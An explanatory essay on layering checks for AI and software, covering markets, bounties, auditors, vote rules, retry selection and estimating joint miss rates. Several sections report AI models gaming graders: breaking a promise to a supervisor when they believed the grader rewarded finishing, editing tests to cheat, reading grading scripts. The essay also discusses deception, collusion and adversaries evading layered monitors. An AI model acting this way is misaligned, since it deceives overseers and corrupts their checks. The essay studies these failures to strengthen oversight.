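Some traders may want the price to be wrong. Suppose informed traders have put the price of "sound" at 20%, and the company that wrote the library pushes it to 80% so that it can ship the product. With b = 100, the company should expect to lose 83, which it may accept if the higher price is worth more than that to it. Anyone who pushes the price back can expect to gain the same 83, so informed traders have a reason to correct the manipulation if they are still watching and the market stays open long enough. A trader who can affect the outcome is more dangerous. For example, a programmer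 could plant a fault and then bet that the library is faulty. Dreber and colleagues guarded against this by barring people from betting on replications they were helping to carry out.

Markets cannot price a disaster that would leave nobody to collect the payout. A contract that pays out if an AI system kills everyone is worthless even to someone who is sure that it will happen, so a price near zero would not show that the risk is low. Insurance has a milder form of the same problem. An insurer with £100 million of capital loses all of it in a £100 million disaster and can lose no more in a £10 billion one. It therefore has little financial reason to investigate what makes the larger disaster likely, and the people who would bear the other £9.9 billion in losses have to rely on another check.

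### Bounties and machine-written reports

A trader in a prediction market loses money by being wrong, but most bug bounties have no penalty for invalid reports. This mattered less when writing a plausible report took hours. According to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026), Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty programme in October 2026 because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers. Google had warned in March about reports of imaginary bugs and of real bugs that hardly mattered. During the same months, it praised its own AI agents for finding bugs that people had missed, as *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) notes.

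The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had ended their bounty in January. LWN describes several remedies that its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had tried first. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. Stenberg still sees value in some AI-assisted reports. According to the blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, more than a hundred good ones had led to corrections in curl.

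Bounties can attract a flood of machine-written reports because sending one can be profitable even if it is probably wrong. If a bounty pays $1,000 and a report costs $1 to produce, sending it is profitable whenever its chance of being right is above one in a thousand. The developers may then have to read a thousand reports to find one bug. If they ask for a $50 deposit, which they return only if the bug is real, sending a report is profitable only if its chance of being right is above 51/1,050, or about 5%. The developers would then read at most about twenty reports per bug. However, the deposit also turns away honest people who cannot spare $50 or do not trust the developers to judge fairly.

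When a bounty is closed or overloaded, it is easy to mistake a lack of reports for evidence that the program has no bugs. Even when the bounty is open, there may be no reports only because nobody looked, or because whoever found a bug sold it to an attacker for more than the bounty.

### Who pays the auditor

Skilled, well-equipped auditors can still report wrong results because their customers want them to. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

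The state already had rules against this. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Duflo and colleagues changed the incentives instead. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups, kept the usual system for one, and made four changes for the other.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
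2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The changes cut these false passes by 80%. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most.

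The four changes were made together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from changing who paid the auditors. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part needs the others. Without the surprise visits, a factory could still bribe its assigned auditor. If factories could choose their auditors, those known to be lenient would still win business, even with surprise visits. Both systems had the weakness that factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day.

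Auditors can fail together when their customer prefers a lenient answer. If an AI company hires three auditors and each hopes to be hired again, they may all overlook the same problem, even if they use different methods and never speak to each other. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from a study of credit ratings, which compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

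### Market making as a way to train AI

A market normally settles on an event, such as a replication. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes one that settles on a person's final opinion, as a way to train a model to answer questions that the person could not judge unaided.

1. One model, the forecaster, predicts what the person will think about a question at the end of the procedure.
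2. A second model, the adversary, shows the person whatever text will move their opinion furthest from that prediction.
3. The forecaster predicts again, and the cycle repeats until its predictions stop changing.

Suppose the forecaster predicts that the person will be 90% confident that a library is safe. The adversary then points out a memory overrun, and the person's confidence drops to 10%. To avoid such errors, the forecaster has to learn to predict 10% from the start. If the overrun is not real, the adversary can next gain by pointing to the line of code that prevents it. The forecast is like a market price, and the adversary is like a trader who profits whenever the price is wrong. Ideally, the forecaster ends up predicting what the person would believe after hearing every relevant argument.

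That belief could still be false. If a misleading argument convinces people and they cannot follow the rebuttal, the forecaster earns its reward by predicting their mistaken opinion. The procedure may let a human reviewer examine more, but it does not add a layer independent of that reviewer. Another risk is that the forecaster predicts honestly during training and behaves differently afterwards. Hubinger offers market making as a good goal to train towards, but does not claim that it removes this risk.

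*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models and presents it as a possible alternative to having models debate each other. It suggests using agents that cannot see past rounds, which should prevent them from carrying out a long-term scheme. However, hiding past rounds does not correct mistakes that the models already share. If a language model also replaces the person, the forecast settles on what that model can be persuaded of, and the adversary will not correct an error that all three models share.

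## Arranging the layers, and what happens when outputs are selected to pass them

A team layering checks on a system can start from the faults that system might contain. The table shows which kinds of check could catch each of the five faults in the library that unpacks files. The entries are judgments based on cases like the attack on the Lean version of zlib, not measured rates.

| Fault | Neural | Rule-based | Formal | Human | Market |
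|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory overrun | Maybe | Often, by fuzzing | Yes, in code that a theorem covers | Maybe | If somebody can trigger it |
| Wrong output on a rare input | Seldom | Only if a test uses that input | Yes, if the specification is right | Seldom | If somebody finds the input |
| Unlimited memory use | Maybe | Yes, if the fuzzer limits memory | No, because no theorem mentions it | Maybe | If the terms count it as a fault |
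| Misread file format | Only with the official format to hand | Only with files from other programs | Seldom | If the reviewer knows the format | If files from other programs settle the claim |
| Bug in the runtime | Seldom | Maybe, while the program runs | No, because the proof assumes the runtime is correct | Seldom | If the bounty covers the runtime |

A market pays people to use the other four kinds of check and has no method of its own. Its main benefit is that it attracts people who would not otherwise have checked.

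Each column shows how good one kind of check is, but a fault gets through only if every check in its row fails. Proof is the best check for the first two faults but is little or no help with the other three. A fuzzer that limits memory would catch unlimited memory use and might catch the runtime bug. Testing the library on a few archives made by other programs would expose the misread format, so it would probably help more than adding another AI judge.

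### What a new layer adds

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much several layers of checks add to one another. The layers had to stop AI agents from taking harmful actions, such as deleting a company's database. One layer searched each proposed action for 174 text patterns, and the others were AI judges. Of 560 harmful actions, the patterns missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, almost five times the rate expected if their misses were independent.

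Yang then added a fourth layer, either the patterns or another judge, to each possible panel of three judges. Over the four panels, the patterns caught 86 actions that the judges had let through, while a fourth judge caught 22. Extra patterns for cloud services reduced the pattern layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, which would look like progress to a team that looked only at that rate, but they caught nothing that any of the panels had missed.

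These results overstate how well the patterns work, because their developers had adjusted them using many of the same actions. The patterns missed 53% of 87 harmful actions from areas they did not target, such as cloud identity and networking. Their misses also overlapped more with the judges' misses on another team's collection of risky scripts, where the number of joint misses was about halfway between what independence and complete overlap would produce. Rules and judges seem to complement each other, but a team would have to measure how much on its own cases.

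### Combination rules

Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of faults and falsely reject 5% of sound outputs. The results depend heavily on the combination rule.

| Rule | Misses | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Any one check may reject | 0.1³ = 0.1% | 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% |
| The majority decides | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% | 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7% |
| All three must agree to reject | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% | 0.05³ = 0.01% |

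Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are faulty. Compared with a majority vote, giving every check a veto stops about 2.7 more faulty outputs but rejects about 122 more sound ones. The veto is worth having if a missed fault does more than about 45 times as much harm as a false rejection. This is easily true when the output is an action that deletes a database, but probably not when it is a product description.

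Shared misses weaken the case for a veto. Suppose all three checks miss the same 5% of faults and miss the others independently, so that each still misses 10% overall. The veto then misses 5.0% and the majority 5.8%. If false rejections remain independent, the veto is now better only if stopping one extra fault is worth about 160 false rejections.

A false rejection does more harm when the system cannot try again. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed an AI agent that fixes bugs in real software. With one attempt per bug, the agent fixed 32.5% of them. When it submitted only the fixes that an AI judge approved, it fixed 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method therefore selected no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two and a stricter one for four or more.

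Under majority voting, adding votes can also increase the share of wrong answers accepted. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to competition maths problems, and a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight. Voting amplifies whatever most judges already believe, so the majority of nine randomly chosen verdicts will accept a wrong answer about 95% of the time if it fools 75% of judges, but only about 5% of the time if it fools 25%. On the maths problems, using nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of hard science questions, it reduced that share by a quarter. A trial on questions with known answers can show whether to expect an increase or a reduction.

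Some checks can refer a case to a human instead of accepting or rejecting it. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. A combination rule should state who handles referrals, because a referral can stop a harmful action only if someone reads it.

### Common causes

If the file library's specification describes the format incorrectly, the library can pass tests, a formal proof and a human review based on that specification, even if each check is done correctly. Keeping the checks separate would not help, because the error is in the specification they share.

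*Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi, 2026) describes a system used at HireNimbus, the authors' company, which builds software for small service firms. The system first turns each request into a contract, a detailed specification of what the software must do. One AI agent writes the code from the contract, and another writes tests from the same contract without seeing the code or the first agent's reasoning. In three to four weeks the system produced 17 features, and the company caught five bugs or omissions before merging the code.

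One feature let homeowners pay invoices in an app. The payment code passed its tests on the second cycle, but it did not deduct deposits that customers had paid outside the payment service Stripe, and it did not apply discounts correctly to the final amount. The contract left out the rules for both, so neither the agent that wrote the code nor the agent that tested it had instructions to cover them.

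The company responded by reviewing contracts more carefully before any coding starts. Its system also sorts test failures into bugs, contract gaps, contract ambiguities, and noise. Another attempt at the code makes sense for a bug, but if the contract is ambiguous, somebody has to clarify it first.

Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may also share blind spots because the underlying models learned from similar data. The contract alone explains the payment faults, so they are not evidence of this. The case is one company's account of its own product, with no comparison group, so it can't show how many more faults would have escaped if one agent had written both the code and the tests.

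Changing who writes the tests does not help if the requirement is unclear. *AuraForge* (2026) compared human-written and machine-written security tests. Nine wrong verdicts from the human-written tests and five from the machine-written ones occurred because it was unclear how far the requirement extended, for example whether it included a related bug that the official report did not name. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a similar risk in economic theory. If one AI model proposes a proof and another tries to refute it, a flawed step that both accept will survive.

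At least one layer therefore needs its own source of information. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority. That way, one faulty sensor or map can't defeat every layer. Independent authority matters because a reviewer who finds a fault can't stop a release if only the sales manager can delay it.

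*Verification Trap* (2026) applies a similar idea to code that a model writes from a task description containing a false premise. In some experiments, the model that writes the tests receives the same false premise. Disagreement between these tests and a separate set written from a clean description serves as a warning. This check requires a description without the error, just as the file library needs archives from programs whose authors understood the format correctly.

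### Seven techniques and the failures they share

Common causes can also affect whole methods of making AI systems safe. Dung and Mai compared seven such methods, mostly ways of training a model, and asked which of seven conditions might make each one fail.

- **Cost:** developers avoid the technique because it is expensive or makes their systems less capable.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
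- **Deception:** early in training, models start to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another work together against their developers.
- **Spillover:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways.
- **Judging:** it is not much easier to judge an output than to produce it.
- **Generalisation:** a model that learned to behave well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

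In the table, × means the technique may fail under the condition, – means it has no particular weakness there, and ? means the answer is unclear.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (people rate a model's outputs) | – | × | × | – | × | × | × |
| AI feedback (a model rates them by written rules) | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
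| Weak-to-strong training (a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model) | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Debate (two models argue before a human judge) | ? | × | – | × | × | × | × |
| Representation engineering (researchers adjust a model's internal activity) | – | – | × | – | – | – | × |
| Scientist AI (a model explains and predicts but pursues no goals) | × | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification (a person divides tasks among AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the results) | × | – | – | – | – | – | × |

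Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap because they fit the way companies already train models. For much the same reason, they share five of the seven failure conditions. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same failure conditions, so by this analysis, adding one to the other protects against no further conditions. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only dangerous generalisation may defeat both. However, Dung and Mai know of no highly capable system that has used debate in its training.

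A company could not simply add all seven methods as interchangeable layers. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model gains its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, but companies now develop most abilities first. Scientist AI would need a new design.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and every mark in the table is a judgment. A cross doesn't show how likely a failure is, so two techniques with the same crosses might still fail on different occasions. The text and table also disagree in places. According to the text, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists neither as a weakness. Adding both would give it four weaknesses instead of two, and Dung and Mai recommend it partly because it has so few. The text also describes Scientist AI as definitely vulnerable to extreme capability, where the table has a question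 mark. Neither disagreement affects the result for the three cheap techniques, which is the most useful part of the analysis.

Dung told Foom, an online magazine, that there had been little systematic thinking about what defence in depth means for AI safety. The table is a reasonable start, but it can't provide a joint failure rate.

### Retrying until something passes

Developers often let a model retry until one of its outputs passes. This can make a good stack of checks unreliable on hard tasks. Suppose the stack misses 0.1% of bad outputs and accepts 90% of good ones, and let b be the share of the model's outputs that are bad.

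1. On any attempt, the stack accepts a bad output with probability 0.001b.
2. It accepts a good output with probability 0.9(1 − b).
3. Otherwise, it rejects the output and the model tries again.

The share of accepted outputs that are bad is therefore

0.001b / (0.001b + 0.9(1 − b)).

If 20% of attempts are bad, the share of passing outputs that are bad is 0.0002/0.7202, or about 0.03%. If 99.9% are bad, it is 0.000999/0.001899, or about 53%. The checks are equally good in both cases, but on the hard task good outputs are so rare that the few bad ones the stack misses outnumber the good ones that pass.

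With only one attempt, about 0.1% of hard tasks would end with a bad output accepted. Retrying without limit raises this to 53%, after an average of 527 attempts. A limit of ten attempts would keep it to about 1%, though about 98% of the tasks would then end with no answer. Iyengar gives an exact formula for any number of attempts. If s is the probability that the stack accepts something on one attempt, the share of tasks that end with a good output after at most n attempts is

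(0.9(1 − b)/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

As n grows, this approaches the share of accepted outputs that are good, and no number of further attempts can raise it above that.

Adding a layer can help if it misses different errors from the existing layers. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that when several checks err independently given whether the output is correct, each one multiplies the odds that an accepted output is correct by a fixed factor. The factor is the share of good outputs the check accepts divided by the share of bad outputs it accepts. On the hard task, the original stack accepts about 1.1 bad outputs for every good one. An independent check that misses 10% of bad outputs and accepts 95% of good ones would reduce the bad share of accepted outputs from 53% to about 10%. If the new check missed everything the stack misses, the bad share would rise slightly, to 54%, because the check would reject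 only good outputs.

Rao, Yu and colleagues found this pattern in real maths answers (*Mining or Synthesis?*, 2026). They asked human experts to mark answers that an automatic checker had accepted. The experts judged 28% to be wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Harder problems may also be harder to check, so the rarity of good answers may not explain the whole increase. Two AI judges marked the same answers and found far fewer errors. They judged only 24% and 13% to be wrong in the group that had needed five to eight attempts, so a team that relied on them would have seriously underestimated the problem. Knowing how many earlier attempts were rejected would therefore help a human reviewer, who would otherwise see only the answer that passed.

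Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already shown the effect in programming. They let models retry until a program passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then judged the program with a much larger set. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they retried. When the researchers penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if they ignored the compute each attempt used. If the penalty for a wrong program was much larger than the benefit of a right one, it was sometimes best not to use the weaker model at all.

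Even a few random errors by a check can remove much of the gain from selection. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) used a small model that solved 21% of school maths problems on a single attempt. Using a perfect check to choose among 32 attempts raised this to 77%, but reversing 10% of the check's verdicts lowered it to 53%. Checking only the answer's format left accuracy at 21%.

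The miss rate also depends on which model produced the outputs. When Iyengar compared 17 models on a set of programming problems, the ordinary tests missed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o, which wrote fewer wrong programs. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that a larger share of a weak model's accepted programs are wrong, because a weak model writes so many more wrong programs. A team that switches to a better model should therefore measure the miss rate of its checks again.

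### Training a model on the verdicts

Training on the verdicts changes what a model produces, while retrying only selects from what it already produces. Suppose a stack catches 999 of a model's bad outputs and misses one. If the developer rewards the model only for accepted outputs, training discourages whatever led to the 999 and encourages whatever led to the one. The model may produce fewer bad outputs overall, but a growing share will be the kind the stack misses. The stack's miss rate can therefore rise from 0.1% towards 100% even if the checks stay the same. The model that learned to answer maths problems with a lone brace is a simple example.

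A model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader wants and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model trying to please the grader and one trying to please its developer behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed about the grader.

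The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

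| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believed the grader rewarded honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version's honesty therefore depended far more on what it thought the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless choices of programming style. When the grader's preferred style conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leaders or the law, later versions chose the grader's style more often. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat by editing its tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its choice of style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

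This is good evidence that training can teach a model to follow its grader, but it comes mostly from one training run and short programming tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main programming tests and mixed on the other two. The documents may have affected the models in other ways. For example, both sets made the early version break fewer promises, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. The study also did not measure how many faults a stack of checks would miss.

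Reward-seeking could still cause several layers to miss the same fault. If a model behaves well because it expects to be checked, then tests, AI judges and human reviewers may all approve it under those conditions and be wrong about how it behaves when nobody is checking. A proof about a program the model wrote is less vulnerable because the theorem holds whatever the model was trying to do, but the specification may not capture what people intended.

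As a precaution, developers can keep at least one layer out of training, so that the model gets no reward for passing it. They also have to avoid using that layer to choose among many trained versions. If they train 100 versions and release the one that does best on that layer, they are again selecting for whatever it misses.

### When an adversary chooses the fault

A reader of Foom's article about Dung and Mai objected that correlations between failures don't matter against an intelligent adversary, who can make normally unrelated failures happen at the same time. The article's writer accepted the criticism. Yang also warns that a low joint miss rate on ordinary cases gives no protection against an attacker who targets the joint misses, and adversarial transfer between models increases this risk.

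Defenders of layering can reply that the adversary rarely knows every layer. It cannot test a plan without risking an alarm, and some layers limit what it can do, for example by denying it network access.

Which side is right depends largely on how many attempts the adversary gets. Suppose each attempt has one chance in a thousand of getting past every layer. An adversary that can make 1,000 independent attempts without consequences will succeed at least once with probability

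1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If people shut the adversary out after its first rejection, its chance of success is 0.1%. The first figure would be higher if the adversary learned from each rejection.

The objection is therefore strong when an adversary can study the checks or test them freely. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past two proof checkers whose code was public. Training on the verdicts creates similar conditions, even if the model has no hostile intent, because the model gets a huge number of attempts and a signal after each one. The objection is also strong when the layers share a cause of failure, since the adversary then needs to find only one weakness.

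The reply is more convincing when people investigate every rejection and at least one layer is both secret and separate from training. Secrecy alone is a weak defence against a capable model. In some of Højmark and colleagues' tests, versions of o3 looked for or read the grading script in up to a third of runs. Developers should therefore assume that a model may learn about any check it can reach from its working environment.

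The objection goes too far in treating overlap as irrelevant. An adversary has to find a fault that every layer misses, and knowing all the layers will not help if no such fault exists. A high average overlap shows that there are many such faults to find, although a low one doesn't prove that there are none. Combining different kinds of safeguard can also help against deliberate attack. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. Adding a second safeguard, which acts on the model's internal activity, made them more resistant to some attacks than filtering alone, though a more capable adversary might try attacks that the researchers did not.

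## Measuring what the layers catch together

A team may have good reason to think that its layers rarely miss the same fault, yet not know how rarely. A fault that every layer misses goes unflagged. Ordinary records also contain little information about overlap, because most stacks stop at the first rejection without checking whether the later layers would have caught the same fault.

### Planting known faults

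Fault seeding avoids this problem by using faults that the team already knows about.

1. The team makes many copies of a sound program and puts one known fault into each.
2. It runs every layer on every copy, even if an earlier layer has rejected it.
3. It records which layers caught which faults.
4. The share of faults that no layer caught is an estimate of the joint miss rate.
5. The number of faults that only one layer caught is what that layer adds to the others.

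Suppose a team plants 100 faults, and its three layers together catch 90.

| Layer | Faults caught | Caught by no other layer |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 70 | 10 |
| Test suite | 60 | 2 |
| Fuzzer | 30 | 12 |

The fuzzer caught the fewest faults overall but the most that no other layer caught. The test suite caught twice as many faults as the fuzzer, but dropping it would let only two more through. The estimated joint miss rate is 10%, but with only 100 faults the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 18%.

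Counting every fault equally can also mislead. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method can find many faults but barely improve reliability if those faults rarely make the program fail. Suppose nine of the ten escaped faults each cause one failure in a billion uses, and the tenth causes one in a thousand. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the tenth, so the team has to weight each fault by how often it would cause a failure.

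The main weakness of seeding is that people can plant only the faults they think of. They often make small artificial changes, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve language models as reviewers of code that describes computer chips, mostly on real bugs made by language models. It found that artificial bugs made the reviewers look safer than they were.

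Faults from past projects are more realistic. The railway experiment used faults from fieldwork, and *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes experiments in which Briand and colleagues put 15 to 29 real defects back into each of four requirements documents. But someone had already found each of those faults, so a collection of past faults leaves out the ones that every existing method misses.

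Seeding can also help explain why failures coincide. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an experiment on separately written programs for protecting a nuclear reactor. The researchers could switch on one fault at a time in each program, so they could compare how often two faults caused failures together with the rate expected if the failures were independent. Some pairs caused failures together far more often than expected, and others far less often. In some pairs, one program's errors always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0, so the two programs could never be wrong at once.

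Other pairs coincided often even though the faults had little in common. The programs set one output to 1 if any of several conditions was true, so an error in one condition affected the output only when all the others were false. Suppose this happens on a share P₀ of inputs, and the two programs make independent internal errors at rates e₁ and e₂. They then fail visibly at rates e₁P₀ and e₂P₀, and fail together at rate e₁e₂P₀. Compared with independence, joint failures are more common by a factor of

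e₁e₂P₀ / (e₁P₀ × e₂P₀) = 1/P₀.

If P₀ is 1%, they are 100 times as common. A fuzzer and a test suite could miss the same fault for a similar reason if the faulty code runs only under a condition that their inputs rarely meet.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Capture-recapture estimates the number of hidden faults without planting any. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. Researchers introduced the method to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

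Suppose one layer finds 40 faults, another finds 30, and 20 of these are the same.

1. The second layer found 20 of the first layer's 40 faults, so it seems to find half of all faults.
2. If its 30 faults are half of the total, the total is 60.
3. Together the layers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different faults, so about 10 are still hidden.

If two layers find n₁ and n₂ faults, and m of those faults are found by both, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. Chapman's version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, corrects for small numbers and gives 59.5 here.

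The first step may be wrong, because the faults that the first layer found may be easier to find than the rest. In the earlier example, two reviewers each miss 10% of the easy faults and 90% of the hard ones. If they check a program with 50 of each, each reviewer finds 50 faults on average, and 41 of those are the same. The estimated total is therefore 50 × 50/41 ≈ 61. Together they have found 59 different faults, so the estimate leaves two still hidden, when there are actually 41.

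The size of the error depends on the covariance of the two difficulty functions. If N is the true number of faults and the layers catch shares c₁ and c₂ of them, the estimate will be close to

N × c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + Cov(a, b)).

A positive covariance between the layers' detections makes the capture-recapture estimate of total errors too low, and a negative one makes it too high. When the layers share blind spots, the method therefore underestimates how many errors remain, and relying on it is most dangerous.

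An analyst who doubts that the layers are independent can give a range instead. Let r be the odds that the second layer catches a fault the first one caught, divided by the odds that it catches a fault the first one missed. Independent layers have r = 1. In the example with 40 and 30 faults, 10r faults are hidden, so a range of 1 to 3 for r gives 10 to 30 hidden faults. For the two reviewers, r is about 21. The analyst has to choose the range for r by judgment, because calculating r requires the number of faults that both layers missed.

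Experiments with human inspectors confirm that the estimates tend to be too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were large. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute the problem to assumptions that software development does not fully meet, and propose a correction based on experience. Using four AI judges might not help, since four judges with similar errors may provide little more information than one.

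An analyst also has to decide whether two reports describe the same fault. If the layers share 20 faults but the analyst wrongly matches five more, the estimated total drops from 60 to 48. If the analyst fails to match five of the 20, it rises to 80.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method where the true number was known, using it to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. The test system replayed recorded sessions, about 330 actions at a time, while the relays that carried two of the logs were shut down and restarted. A third record came from the final state of the system, such as which database entries had changed. This record missed any action that a later action had undone, but relay failures did not affect it.

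With all three records, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. With only the two logs, it did so in 10, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. Both logs had lost the same actions in the same outage, so their remaining entries matched closely. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their records. Counting those as failures would reduce the success rate with three records from 97% to 90%, still far above the 4% with two logs.

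Adding a record that fails in a different way can therefore make capture-recapture work, but the result doesn't show whether it has. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final state could not show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. Theodoro recommends checking the system's design for anything that could make both records miss the same actions before trusting the estimate.

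Fault reports from a program's users can also be used to estimate the chance that the next fault they encounter will be one nobody has seen. If users have encountered faults n times, and s of the faults have turned up exactly once, *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) uses s/n as the estimate. If fault i accounts for a share pᵢ of encounters, the average of s/n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The true chance averages Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, which can't be larger because each term is multiplied by an extra 1 − pᵢ, which is at most one.

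In simulations with 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%. The bound holds only on average, so a single sample can give a figure that is too low. Real bug reports also rarely show how many users encountered each fault, and users can't report wrong results they don't notice.

### Testing the whole stack

The most direct method is to run the whole stack on many faulty items and count how many get through. If none does, the joint miss rate p may still be above zero. The chance of no joint miss in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

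(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The team can then be 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below 3/n. With 300 trials the bound is 1%, and a bound of one in a million needs three million trials without a single miss.

Each trial needs an item known to be faulty. If one output in a hundred is faulty, finding 300 faulty ones means examining about 30,000. The team can instead test the finished system on ordinary inputs, but the failure rate then depends on how often faults occur as well as how often the layers miss them.

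Bloomfield and Rushby also require that the tests be random samples of real use, that the procedure for judging each result be correct, and that future use resemble past use. Fuzzing often breaks the first of these conditions. The 105 million runs in the attack on the Lean version of zlib found no memory fault in the proved code. If those inputs had been random samples of ordinary use, the bound on memory faults would be about one in 35 million runs. But fuzzers are designed to produce unusual inputs, and these runs mostly checked for crashes, so the figure would be very weak evidence of how often users get wrong output.

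Systems that must hardly ever fail would need an impossible amount of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, which is about 1.1 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

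Butler and Finelli show that engineers can't avoid this much testing by testing three versions of a program separately and multiplying their failure rates. A voting system fails if two versions fail together, so its failure rate can't be lower than the joint failure rate of any pair. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to show that each pair fails together less often than that, which takes as much testing as before.

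In their example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, a given pair would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose the real rate is once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would then have about a 92% chance of producing no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions are independent. If they did, their estimate of the system's failure rate would be more than 300 times too low. By the 3/n rule, a clean 100-year test shows only that joint failures happen less than about once in 290,000 hours.

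Experiments can therefore disprove independence, as Knight and Leveson did, but they can't confirm it at very low failure rates. A more complicated model of joint failures doesn't help, because somebody would still have to show that the model holds at those rates.

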